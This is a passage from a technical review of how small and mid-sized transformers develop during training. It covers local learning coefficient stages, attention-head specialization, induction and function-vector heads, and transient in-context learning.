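The evidence on timing is weaker. The study plots each run's curves but does not list the boundary times. The curves look similar, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic and spans a several-hundredfold range of training, so a boundary that came 20% later would move by only about 3% of the plot's width. The 10% variation that Aoyama and colleagues found in emergence points would be almost invisible.

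*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied four seeds of the same language model and reports that the stage boundaries "differ by small amounts", without giving figures. It compared all four seeds at the same checkpoints. In the main run, induction patterns were still mixed with other tokens at update 9,000 and had clearly separated by 17,500. The other seeds developed in much the same way, which suggests that their phase changes fell in roughly the same window, and so agree to within about a factor of two. Hoogland and colleagues saved the main run every 10 updates, so if the repeated runs have similar checkpoints, the boundary times could be tabulated and compared far more precisely.

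A shared learning rate schedule could explain some of the agreement among the regression runs. In all of them, the learning rate rose for the first 250,000 updates, until the middle of the fourth stage, and then fell for the rest of training. The language models had a constant learning rate, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

### The development of single heads

The LLC of a whole model can't show which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted it to single heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They held every other weight fixed and measured the volume of low-loss settings for one head. They could also replace the training text with another kind of data, such as computer code, to see how much of a head's structure was used for that data. Their main results come from one seed of the two-layer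 model, but they also did some analysis of others.

The heads' curves were similar early in training and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm with no information about what any head did grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, induction heads ended with low values, while heads that memorized many common sequences ended with high ones. This makes sense because one simple rule takes less information to specify than a long list of sequences.

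The two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Deleting that head mostly harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which confirmed the difference. The two heads also developed in-context learning at different times. A single date for induction can therefore be misleading, even for one layer of a tiny model.

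The same method revealed a reorganization during the previous-token stage. Until then, heads in both layers had separately memorized simple sequences. Some first-layer heads then began to lose these sequences and support second-layer heads that handle harder ones, such as matching nested brackets. This might partly explain why the whole model's LLC falls at that point, but the connection is speculative.

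### Different heads, similar organization

*Embryology of a Language Model* uses a related quantity called susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) had developed for the same small model. For a head *C* and a token *y* in context *x*, it is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right]$$

where φ is the rise in the overall loss from perturbing that head's weights, ℓ is the loss on this token and *L* is the average loss. The value is negative if perturbations that do general damage also tend to make this token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against the token.

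The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context becomes a point in 16 dimensions. The researchers projected 260,000 of these points onto two dimensions at four checkpoints. Between updates 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that completed a repeated pair moved away from the rest. The share of these tokens' variance along the second main axis rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the separation is not just an effect of the projection.

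The final plots looked very similar across the four seeds, although two seeds ended with two previous-token heads and two induction heads and the other two ended with one of each. Counting induction heads alone would overstate the difference between these runs, whose overall organization was nearly the same.

Another structure developed less consistently across seeds. In the plots, space and line-break tokens formed a cluster, arranged by how many similar tokens came before them, which suggests that the model learns to count spaces. All four models ended with such a cluster, but in two seeds it broke away from the other tokens and later rejoined them, while in the other two it never broke away. The researchers do not know why the seeds differed, and they note that their tokenizer probably makes spaces unusually important.

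### Objections to the method

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is almost never at one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and find it surprising that the estimates work at all. But they report stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards *w*\* is strong enough, and they cite sensible results from earlier experiments. They suggest that the method may measure a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point. Wang and colleagues, who use the same estimator on single heads, do not guarantee its values but expect their ordering to be right.

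The sampler also explores much further from the trained weights than the definition suggests. The definition concerns vanishingly small ε, but in practice an estimate requires a choice of scale, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. In the language experiments, the multiplier *n*β was 21.7, so an estimated LLC of 100 means the sampled weights had an average loss 4.6 nats above the trained model's. The plotted estimates for the five seeds lie roughly between 75 and 150. If those runs used the same multiplier, many sampled models did not predict much better than uniform guessing among 5,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 8.5 nats. The estimates could still rise and fall at meaningful times, but such high losses make it hard to treat them as counts of effective weights.

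Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect where the boundaries fall: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope uses time or its logarithm, and the tolerance. Some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. In the language model, the LLC peaks at update 6,500 and reaches a low at 8,500, so its slope changes sign at both. Around 900 and 17,000, the LLC only rises more slowly, so these points count as boundaries only if the tolerance is loose enough. The end of the induction stage, at 17,000, is therefore less certain than its beginning, at 8,500. The dip between 6,500 and 8,500 is small, but it is unlikely to be noise because the same stage appeared under every seed.

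The labels raise a different problem, because the researchers found the stages first and then looked for changes to match them. A small transformer changes in many ways during training, so someone who checks enough measures will probably find one that moves in any given interval. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have found every important change, and they left the last language stage without a label even though the loss fell by 0.34 nats during it. They think the method's main advantage is that it can detect a change before anyone knows what to look for. But Barez and colleagues point out that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

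The falls in the LLC are also difficult to explain. In singular learning theory's standard example, complexity rises as the loss falls, as it does in the theory of deep linear networks, but in the previous-token stage the loss and the LLC fell together. If we ignore the smaller terms in the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner would have preferred the later weights from the start, so a trade-off between fit and complexity can't explain why the model took 8,500 updates to reach them. A lack of training signal, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, seems a more plausible explanation.

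Hoogland and colleagues reply that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, so there could be a general pull towards simpler solutions. They concede that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the more complex solution in the first place, and they leave a full explanation as an open problem. They also don't claim to have shown that degeneracy causes development. An earlier title of the study said that degeneracy drives the stages, but the published title only mentions both.

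### Comparison with curvature

Tracking the loss's curvature through the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, would be simpler but can miss differences in degeneracy. For the losses *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ and *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, every second derivative is zero at the origin, but the LLC there is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

Hoogland and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalues and the trace of the Hessian for the regression model and found that these statistics revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together until about update 20,000, when curvature began to fall while the LLC kept rising. The LLC's advantage over these statistics is limited, since the comparison covers only the regression model and two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the loss.

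Other measures of curvature may work better. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that the loss landscape briefly had a direction of negative curvature during the phase transition in which a model learned to predict line breaks by counting characters. This is expected when training escapes a saddle. The trace sums the curvature in all directions, so it could easily hide a single negative one. Searching for such a direction while induction heads form would test the saddle explanation more directly than the LLC can.

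### Larger models

The 3-million-parameter model still seems to be the largest language model whose training has been divided into stages with the LLC. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the related susceptibility method to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and finds groups of tokens that correspond to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular subjects. It reports that this organization persists across model sizes, but does not use the LLC to divide training into stages.

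Evidence that the early stages recur in larger models comes from the models' behavior, not the LLC. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions during training with simple statistics of text. At first, the predictions increasingly followed the frequency of single words. That influence then declined as the influence of five-word sequences grew. The shift was smaller in smaller models, but the order was the same. This fits the early language stages of Hoogland and colleagues, and the Markov-chain experiments of Edelman and colleagues, in which models also used simpler statistics first. These results don't show whether the later dip in the LLC, or the boundary between previous-token and induction heads, occurs in a larger model.

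The early checkpoints of the repeated Pythia runs are too far apart to place a boundary precisely around the phase change, so a good test would need new runs with more frequent checkpoints. Compute for the estimates is probably not the main obstacle. Hoogland and colleagues expect a reliable estimate of the local learning coefficient to take between 100 and 10,000 sampling steps regardless of model size, and each step to use about as much compute as an ordinary training update.

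## In-context learning after induction heads form

The phase change happens in the first 1 or 2% of a large model's training, but how models use context keeps changing long afterward. In language models, a different type of attention head gradually takes over much of few-shot learning. In some small models trained on synthetic tasks, in-context learning disappears while the training loss is still falling. Within a given experimental setting, these later changes have usually come in the same order across the few seeds tested. Their timing is much more sensitive to the data than the timing of induction heads is, and changing the task can reverse their order.

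### Heads that encode the task

An induction head can only promote tokens that are already in the context, so it is little help with a prompt such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", where the answer, "Cairo", doesn't appear. The model has to infer from the examples that it should name capitals. Function-vector heads help because their output encodes the task. Adding their combined output to a model's computation can make it perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

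To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in prompts with ten examples and measured how much each head could repair the damage. The score of head *a* on task *t* is

$$S_{\text{FV}}=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer *y*, and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on intact prompts for that task. A high score means that inserting this average output brings back the right answer.

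They then deleted between 1% and 20% of the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks not used to score the heads. In every model, deleting the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than deleting the top induction heads, and the gap grew with model size.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are hard to separate. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, but function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector score. Deleting the top 20% of induction heads therefore also removes many function-vector heads. In a second round of deletions, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of the other type. In models with over a billion parameters, deleting induction heads then did about as little harm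 as deleting random heads, while deleting function-vector heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

This comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Their score measures a causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens, so deleting heads chosen by the function-vector score was more likely to hurt few-shot accuracy from the outset. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Still, induction heads with no function-vector role clearly contribute little to these tasks in large models.

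### What remains of the 2022 claim

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in general in-context learning, beyond literal copying. They described repeating arbitrary sequences as a simple form of few-shot learning. The new ablations are evidence against induction heads playing a major role in few-shot learning in large models.

The claim about loss holds up better. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated the deletions and measured the in-context learning score, deleting induction heads had a larger effect than deleting function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, deleting either type had no more effect than deleting random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of induction heads in the 2022 ablations. But the clearest 2022 results came from attention-only models,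 and those ablations held attention patterns fixed, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Induction heads can do more than copy whatever followed the last matching token. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave trained models sequences built from patterns such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" depends on which pattern it belongs to, so attending equally to every token that previously followed "c" fails. Some induction heads in later layers learned, within a single sequence, to attend to continuations from the right pattern, but those in earlier layers did not.

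When Saanum and colleagues deleted all the induction heads from Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions fell to chance performance and the 3-billion-parameter version was severely impaired. Deleting the same number of other heads had little effect. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they also deleted a single previous-token head just below one of the adaptive induction heads. The induction head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier matches, but it barely distinguished between tokens from different patterns.

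These results are compatible with those on function vectors. An induction head can find the answer to a repeated pattern because that answer is already in the context, but many few-shot answers don't appear there. Saanum and colleagues studied fully trained models, so it is unclear whether heads become adaptive during the phase change or later.

### When function-vector heads appear

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared at around 1,000 updates (2.1 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then leveled off or declined slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until training ended at 143,000 updates.

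The order was the same at all seven sizes. The agreement in timing is only approximate because the study used eight checkpoints per model. It also used only one run of each size, so variation between seeds is unknown. The smallest model adds little evidence because its function-vector scores were very low throughout. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to form function-vector heads.

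The final strength of function-vector heads varied with no clear trend across model sizes. The strongest were in the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, possibly because their heads have more dimensions than those in other models of similar size.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt think that induction heads may produce the first gains and function-vector heads the later ones. This would help explain why early studies, which often used small models, attributed so much of in-context learning to induction heads.

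### Induction heads that change function

Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had first scored as highly on induction as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

They offer two explanations. Learning induction first may make the more complex function easier to learn, after which the head stops performing induction. Alternatively, a function-vector head may combine induction with something else, so that its induction score falls only because its attention is divided. They favor the first explanation because deleting function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. However, that explanation doesn't account for why some function-vector heads never scored highly on induction.

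A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see which abilities still develop. Şahin and colleagues came close to this when they trained a model without rewarding repeated pairs. The model still learned few-shot tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, so strong induction heads are probably not necessary for that ability, although the weaker copying that remained could have helped it develop.

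### Three circuits in one task

A model can also form several circuits in turn as it learns to infer a task. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a small network with two attention layers and an MLP on a problem that copying can't solve. Each of three tasks assigns its own labels to the same 64 items. The network sees four labeled items from one task and must label a fifth, so it must infer which task is in use. Accuracy rose in three steps during training.

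| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | Memory only |
| 2 | About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | Memory and the labels shown |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels | Memory and the item–label pairs |

In the first phase, the network remembers the three possible labels for an item and can only guess between them. Minegishi and colleagues explain the second with a simpler version that has two tasks and *K* items, where no two items share a label within a task. The query then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be the other. This happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and the network guesses otherwise, so its accuracy should be

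$$\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

With nine items, that is 75%. Measured accuracy closely matched the theory for several values of *K*.

In the third phase, each label attends to the item before it in the first layer, which is the pattern an induction circuit needs. Here that pattern appears last, after two simpler solutions. Minegishi and colleagues plot several seeds alongside the three phases, which is better evidence that the phases recur in the same order than that they occur at the same point in training.

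Adding more heads made the jumps in accuracy less distinct because different heads specialized in parallel, but attention within the heads still changed abruptly. Pythia's few-shot accuracy could therefore rise smoothly even if individual circuits change suddenly. The gradual rise in average function-vector scores doesn't rule this out, since averaging over many heads can also hide jumps.

### In-context learning that disappears

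Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can fade after a model acquires it, though researchers had mostly assumed it would last. The paper reused the handwritten-character task of Chan and colleagues, but only with sequences in which the final character's class also appears in the context. A model could therefore solve every sequence either by in-context learning or by recalling labels stored in its weights.

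Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 updates, when in-context learning still seemed stable. The 2023 experiments ran for up to 50 million updates. In-context accuracy, tested with newly assigned labels, rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. The effect depended on the model and the data.

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect on the peak or the decline |
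| Wider embeddings | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings of each character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Moderately uneven character frequencies (Zipf exponent 1) | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Very uneven frequencies (exponent 2) | Never appeared |
| Moderate L2 regularization | No decline within the training run |

L2 regularization penalizes large weights. Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context solution needs smaller weights than memorization does. Applying the penalty only to the MLPs or the image encoder also reduced the decline in in-context learning, but applying it only to attention did not. This fits the idea that memorized labels are stored mainly outside the attention layers. The decline returned under the strongest penalties, and those models also never memorized the labels.

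The slower decline in wider models suggests that in-context learning and memorization compete for space in the residual stream. In separate models trained on data that allowed only one of these strategies, extra width consistently helped memorization but not in-context learning. Wider models therefore probably keep in-context learning longer because the two strategies interfere less.

It is less clear why models end up memorizing when both strategies solve the task. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention can never match a context item perfectly, because the softmax always puts some weight on other positions. This leaves a small loss that memorized labels can eventually remove.

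Two seeds of each experiment showed no qualitative differences. The rise and fall therefore occurred in the same order across those seeds and the depths tested, but two seeds are too few to measure how much the timing varies.

### What replaces it

In-context learning also disappears in a two-layer attention-only network, where the change is easier to trace. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on sequences of two labeled characters followed by a query. The characters came from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label.

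The network ended up remembering which label belonged to the query but choosing only among labels in the context, a strategy the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network's accuracy was only 0.08%. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label shown 98.7% of the time.

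To see which strategy dominated, researchers swapped the two labels in the context. A network using the context should then output the swapped label, while one using memorized labels should output the original. The network first used the context and later used memorized labels, with both strategies present between about 3 and 20 million training sequences.

The second layer barely changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues inserted the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before at every checkpoint after the initial phase change. The first-layer heads, however, stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. The former induction heads then selected labels by association rather than by finding a matching character. This differs from Pythia, where a function can persist while the heads that perform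 it change.

Sharing the second layer also helps in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network plateaued for a long time, but one given the final second-layer weights from the ordinary run learned quickly. Weights from a network trained only on the memory-based strategy also worked if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier weights were not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialized. Once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, switching to ordinary data no longer produced in-context learning.

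Singh and colleagues reproduce this mixture of cooperation and competition by extending the toy problem with three vectors to two overlapping products:

$$\mathcal L=\left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The first product represents in-context learning, and the second represents the memory-based strategy. Both include *b* and *c*, which correspond to the second layer, while the last term penalizes keeping both *a* and *d*. The vector *d* takes longer to learn because it is larger. If μ is above zero, even a perfect in-context solution leaves some loss, and in simulations *a* grows first and then shrinks back to zero as *d* replaces it. If μ is zero, the in-context solution stays.

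This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. The context normally shows a different drawing of the query character, which makes matching imperfect. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model with MLPs. The evidence from the larger model is weaker, because the version trained on ordinary data also had not fully lost in-context learning by the end of its run.

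In a few seeds of the two-layer network, changing the initial weights affected when the switch happened but not the general shape of the curves. Data order made little or no difference. The toy problem behaved similarly over 12 seeds, except that some runs never left the initial plateau during the simulation.

The order was less stable when the architecture changed. With MLPs and only five drawings per character, in-context learning disappeared and then returned. With sinusoidal or rotary position encodings instead of learned ones, the two-layer network never acquired in-context learning.

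Whether a strategy lasts also depends on the task. The final strategy in the character task resembles the one in the second phase that Minegishi and colleagues found, since both combine memory with the set of labels in the context. That strategy is temporary in their task because it can't reach full accuracy, but it is sufficient in the character task, so the network can stop using the item–label pairs and keep it.

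### Task diversity and the timing of the switch

If memorizing the training tasks eventually gives a lower loss, the number of tasks should affect how long the general solution survives. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a formula. They compare a predictor that knows only the *D* tasks used in training with one that assumes tasks can come from anywhere in the wider distribution. After *N* updates, the log-odds in favor of the memorizing predictor are

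$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

where Δ*L* is its advantage in loss on the training tasks and the last term is the extra penalty for its complexity. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its penalty grows with *D*. The constants α, β and γ describe how the network learns. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

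$$N^{*}=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

More tasks increase the complexity penalty and can reduce the benefit of memorizing, so the wait grows faster than the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the wait. This account resembles the trade-off between loss and complexity in singular learning theory, but it also predicts how long the wait will last.

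Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, labeling items and predicting draws from urns. In each setting, it closely predicted how far a transformer had moved from one predictor to the other, including in conditions not used to fit it. But its three constants come from fitting it to training runs, so it can't predict in advance when the switch will happen on a new kind of task. The switch also came later than predicted with 256 and 512 tasks, in runs of up to 2 and 10 million updates. The researchers found that transformers with wider MLPs memorized more readily, but their training details list no repeats with different seeds.

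The urn task used a one-layer transformer, which doesn't form induction heads. Memorization still replaced the general solution, so this shift doesn't depend on induction heads.

Induction heads do play a part when the tasks are Markov chains. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) reported four strategies in this setting, which differ in whether the model memorizes chains and whether it counts single states or pairs. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reproduced all four in a two-layer transformer and identified two thresholds.

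| Number of training chains | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Single-state counts, then memorized chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Single-state counts, then an induction head, then memorized chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Single-state counts, then an induction head that remains |

Above the lower threshold, the induction head forms at about the same time however many chains there are. The time at which memorization replaces it varies enormously. Gibson and colleagues found that the gap between the two events grows roughly as

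$$\Delta\tau\propto(K_2^{*}-K)^{-2}$$

where *K* is the number of chains and *K*₂\* is the upper threshold. Leaving aside an offset in their fit, the general solution should last about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500. The points on this curve are medians over four seeds. The upper threshold is itself an extrapolation, and a second method puts it nearer 5,000.

At the lower threshold, the outcome depends on whether the network memorizes the chains or learns the induction circuit first, as in the experiments of Nguyen and Reddy. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit without changing the architecture, the threshold doubled. When they gave the network the identity of each chain, memorization became easier and the threshold rose tenfold. They also trained 64 seeds with 94 chains, and some formed an induction head early while others had not formed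 one after 50,000 updates. Near this threshold, neither the order of the stages nor their timing is consistent across seeds.

The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a reduced model of the memorizing circuit, this capacity grew almost exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain, up to a limit. Removing one layer from the part that reads the vector cut capacity by a factor of ten. Larger models should therefore be able to memorize more tasks, which would make the general solution temporary over a wider range of task diversity. The effect of MLP width in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this.

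In the 2023 character experiments, wider embeddings instead slowed the loss of in-context learning. One possible explanation is that extra width both increases the capacity to memorize and reduces interference between the two strategies, and that which effect is stronger depends on the task. The tests also enlarged different parts of the network, so "model size" is too broad a variable to predict whether the switch will happen earlier or later.

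### Evidence of loss in language models

The memorizing circuit in the Markov-chain task works somewhat like function-vector heads. It averages evidence from the sequence into one vector that identifies the chain, and later parts of the network use that vector to make predictions. When Gibson and colleagues moved the vector from one sequence to another, the model predicted as though it were seeing the other chain. In Pythia, and in this task when the number of chains is intermediate, a circuit that represents the task becomes important after induction heads have formed. But the shift to this circuit hurts the small transformer's performance on new chains, whereas Pythia's few-shot accuracy keeps improving.

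Few-shot accuracy rose throughout training, up to 300 billion tokens, in all seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt examined. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, had by then trained on over 4,000 tokens per parameter. This result is some evidence against the 2023 transience study's warning that small models might lose in-context learning if they are trained for a very long time.

Natural text contains many different items and follows a Zipf distribution, and both properties delayed the loss of in-context learning in the character task. Language models may also see most associations too rarely to rely on memory alone. In the two-layer network, the memory-based strategy took over after about 20 million sequences, by which time each kind of character had been the query roughly 1,600 times. Only fairly common associations recur that often in text, so any loss might affect familiar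 words and facts first and might not affect rare ones.

Şahin and colleagues deliberately stopped rewarding repetition, so their model's worsening in-context learning score is not evidence that in-context learning fades in ordinary training. In the 2023 study, in-context learning faded sooner when the items were token vectors from LLaMA language models than when they were images, but the models being trained were still learning artificial labels rather than predicting text.

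Rising few-shot accuracy doesn't fully rule out a similar change in ordinary language models. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming capitals or translating words, the examples match associations the model learned in training. A model could identify the task from the prompt and recall the answer, so its accuracy could rise even if it was getting worse at learning new associations from context. Tests with swapped or invented labels would distinguish recall from learning in context, as they did in the two-layer network.
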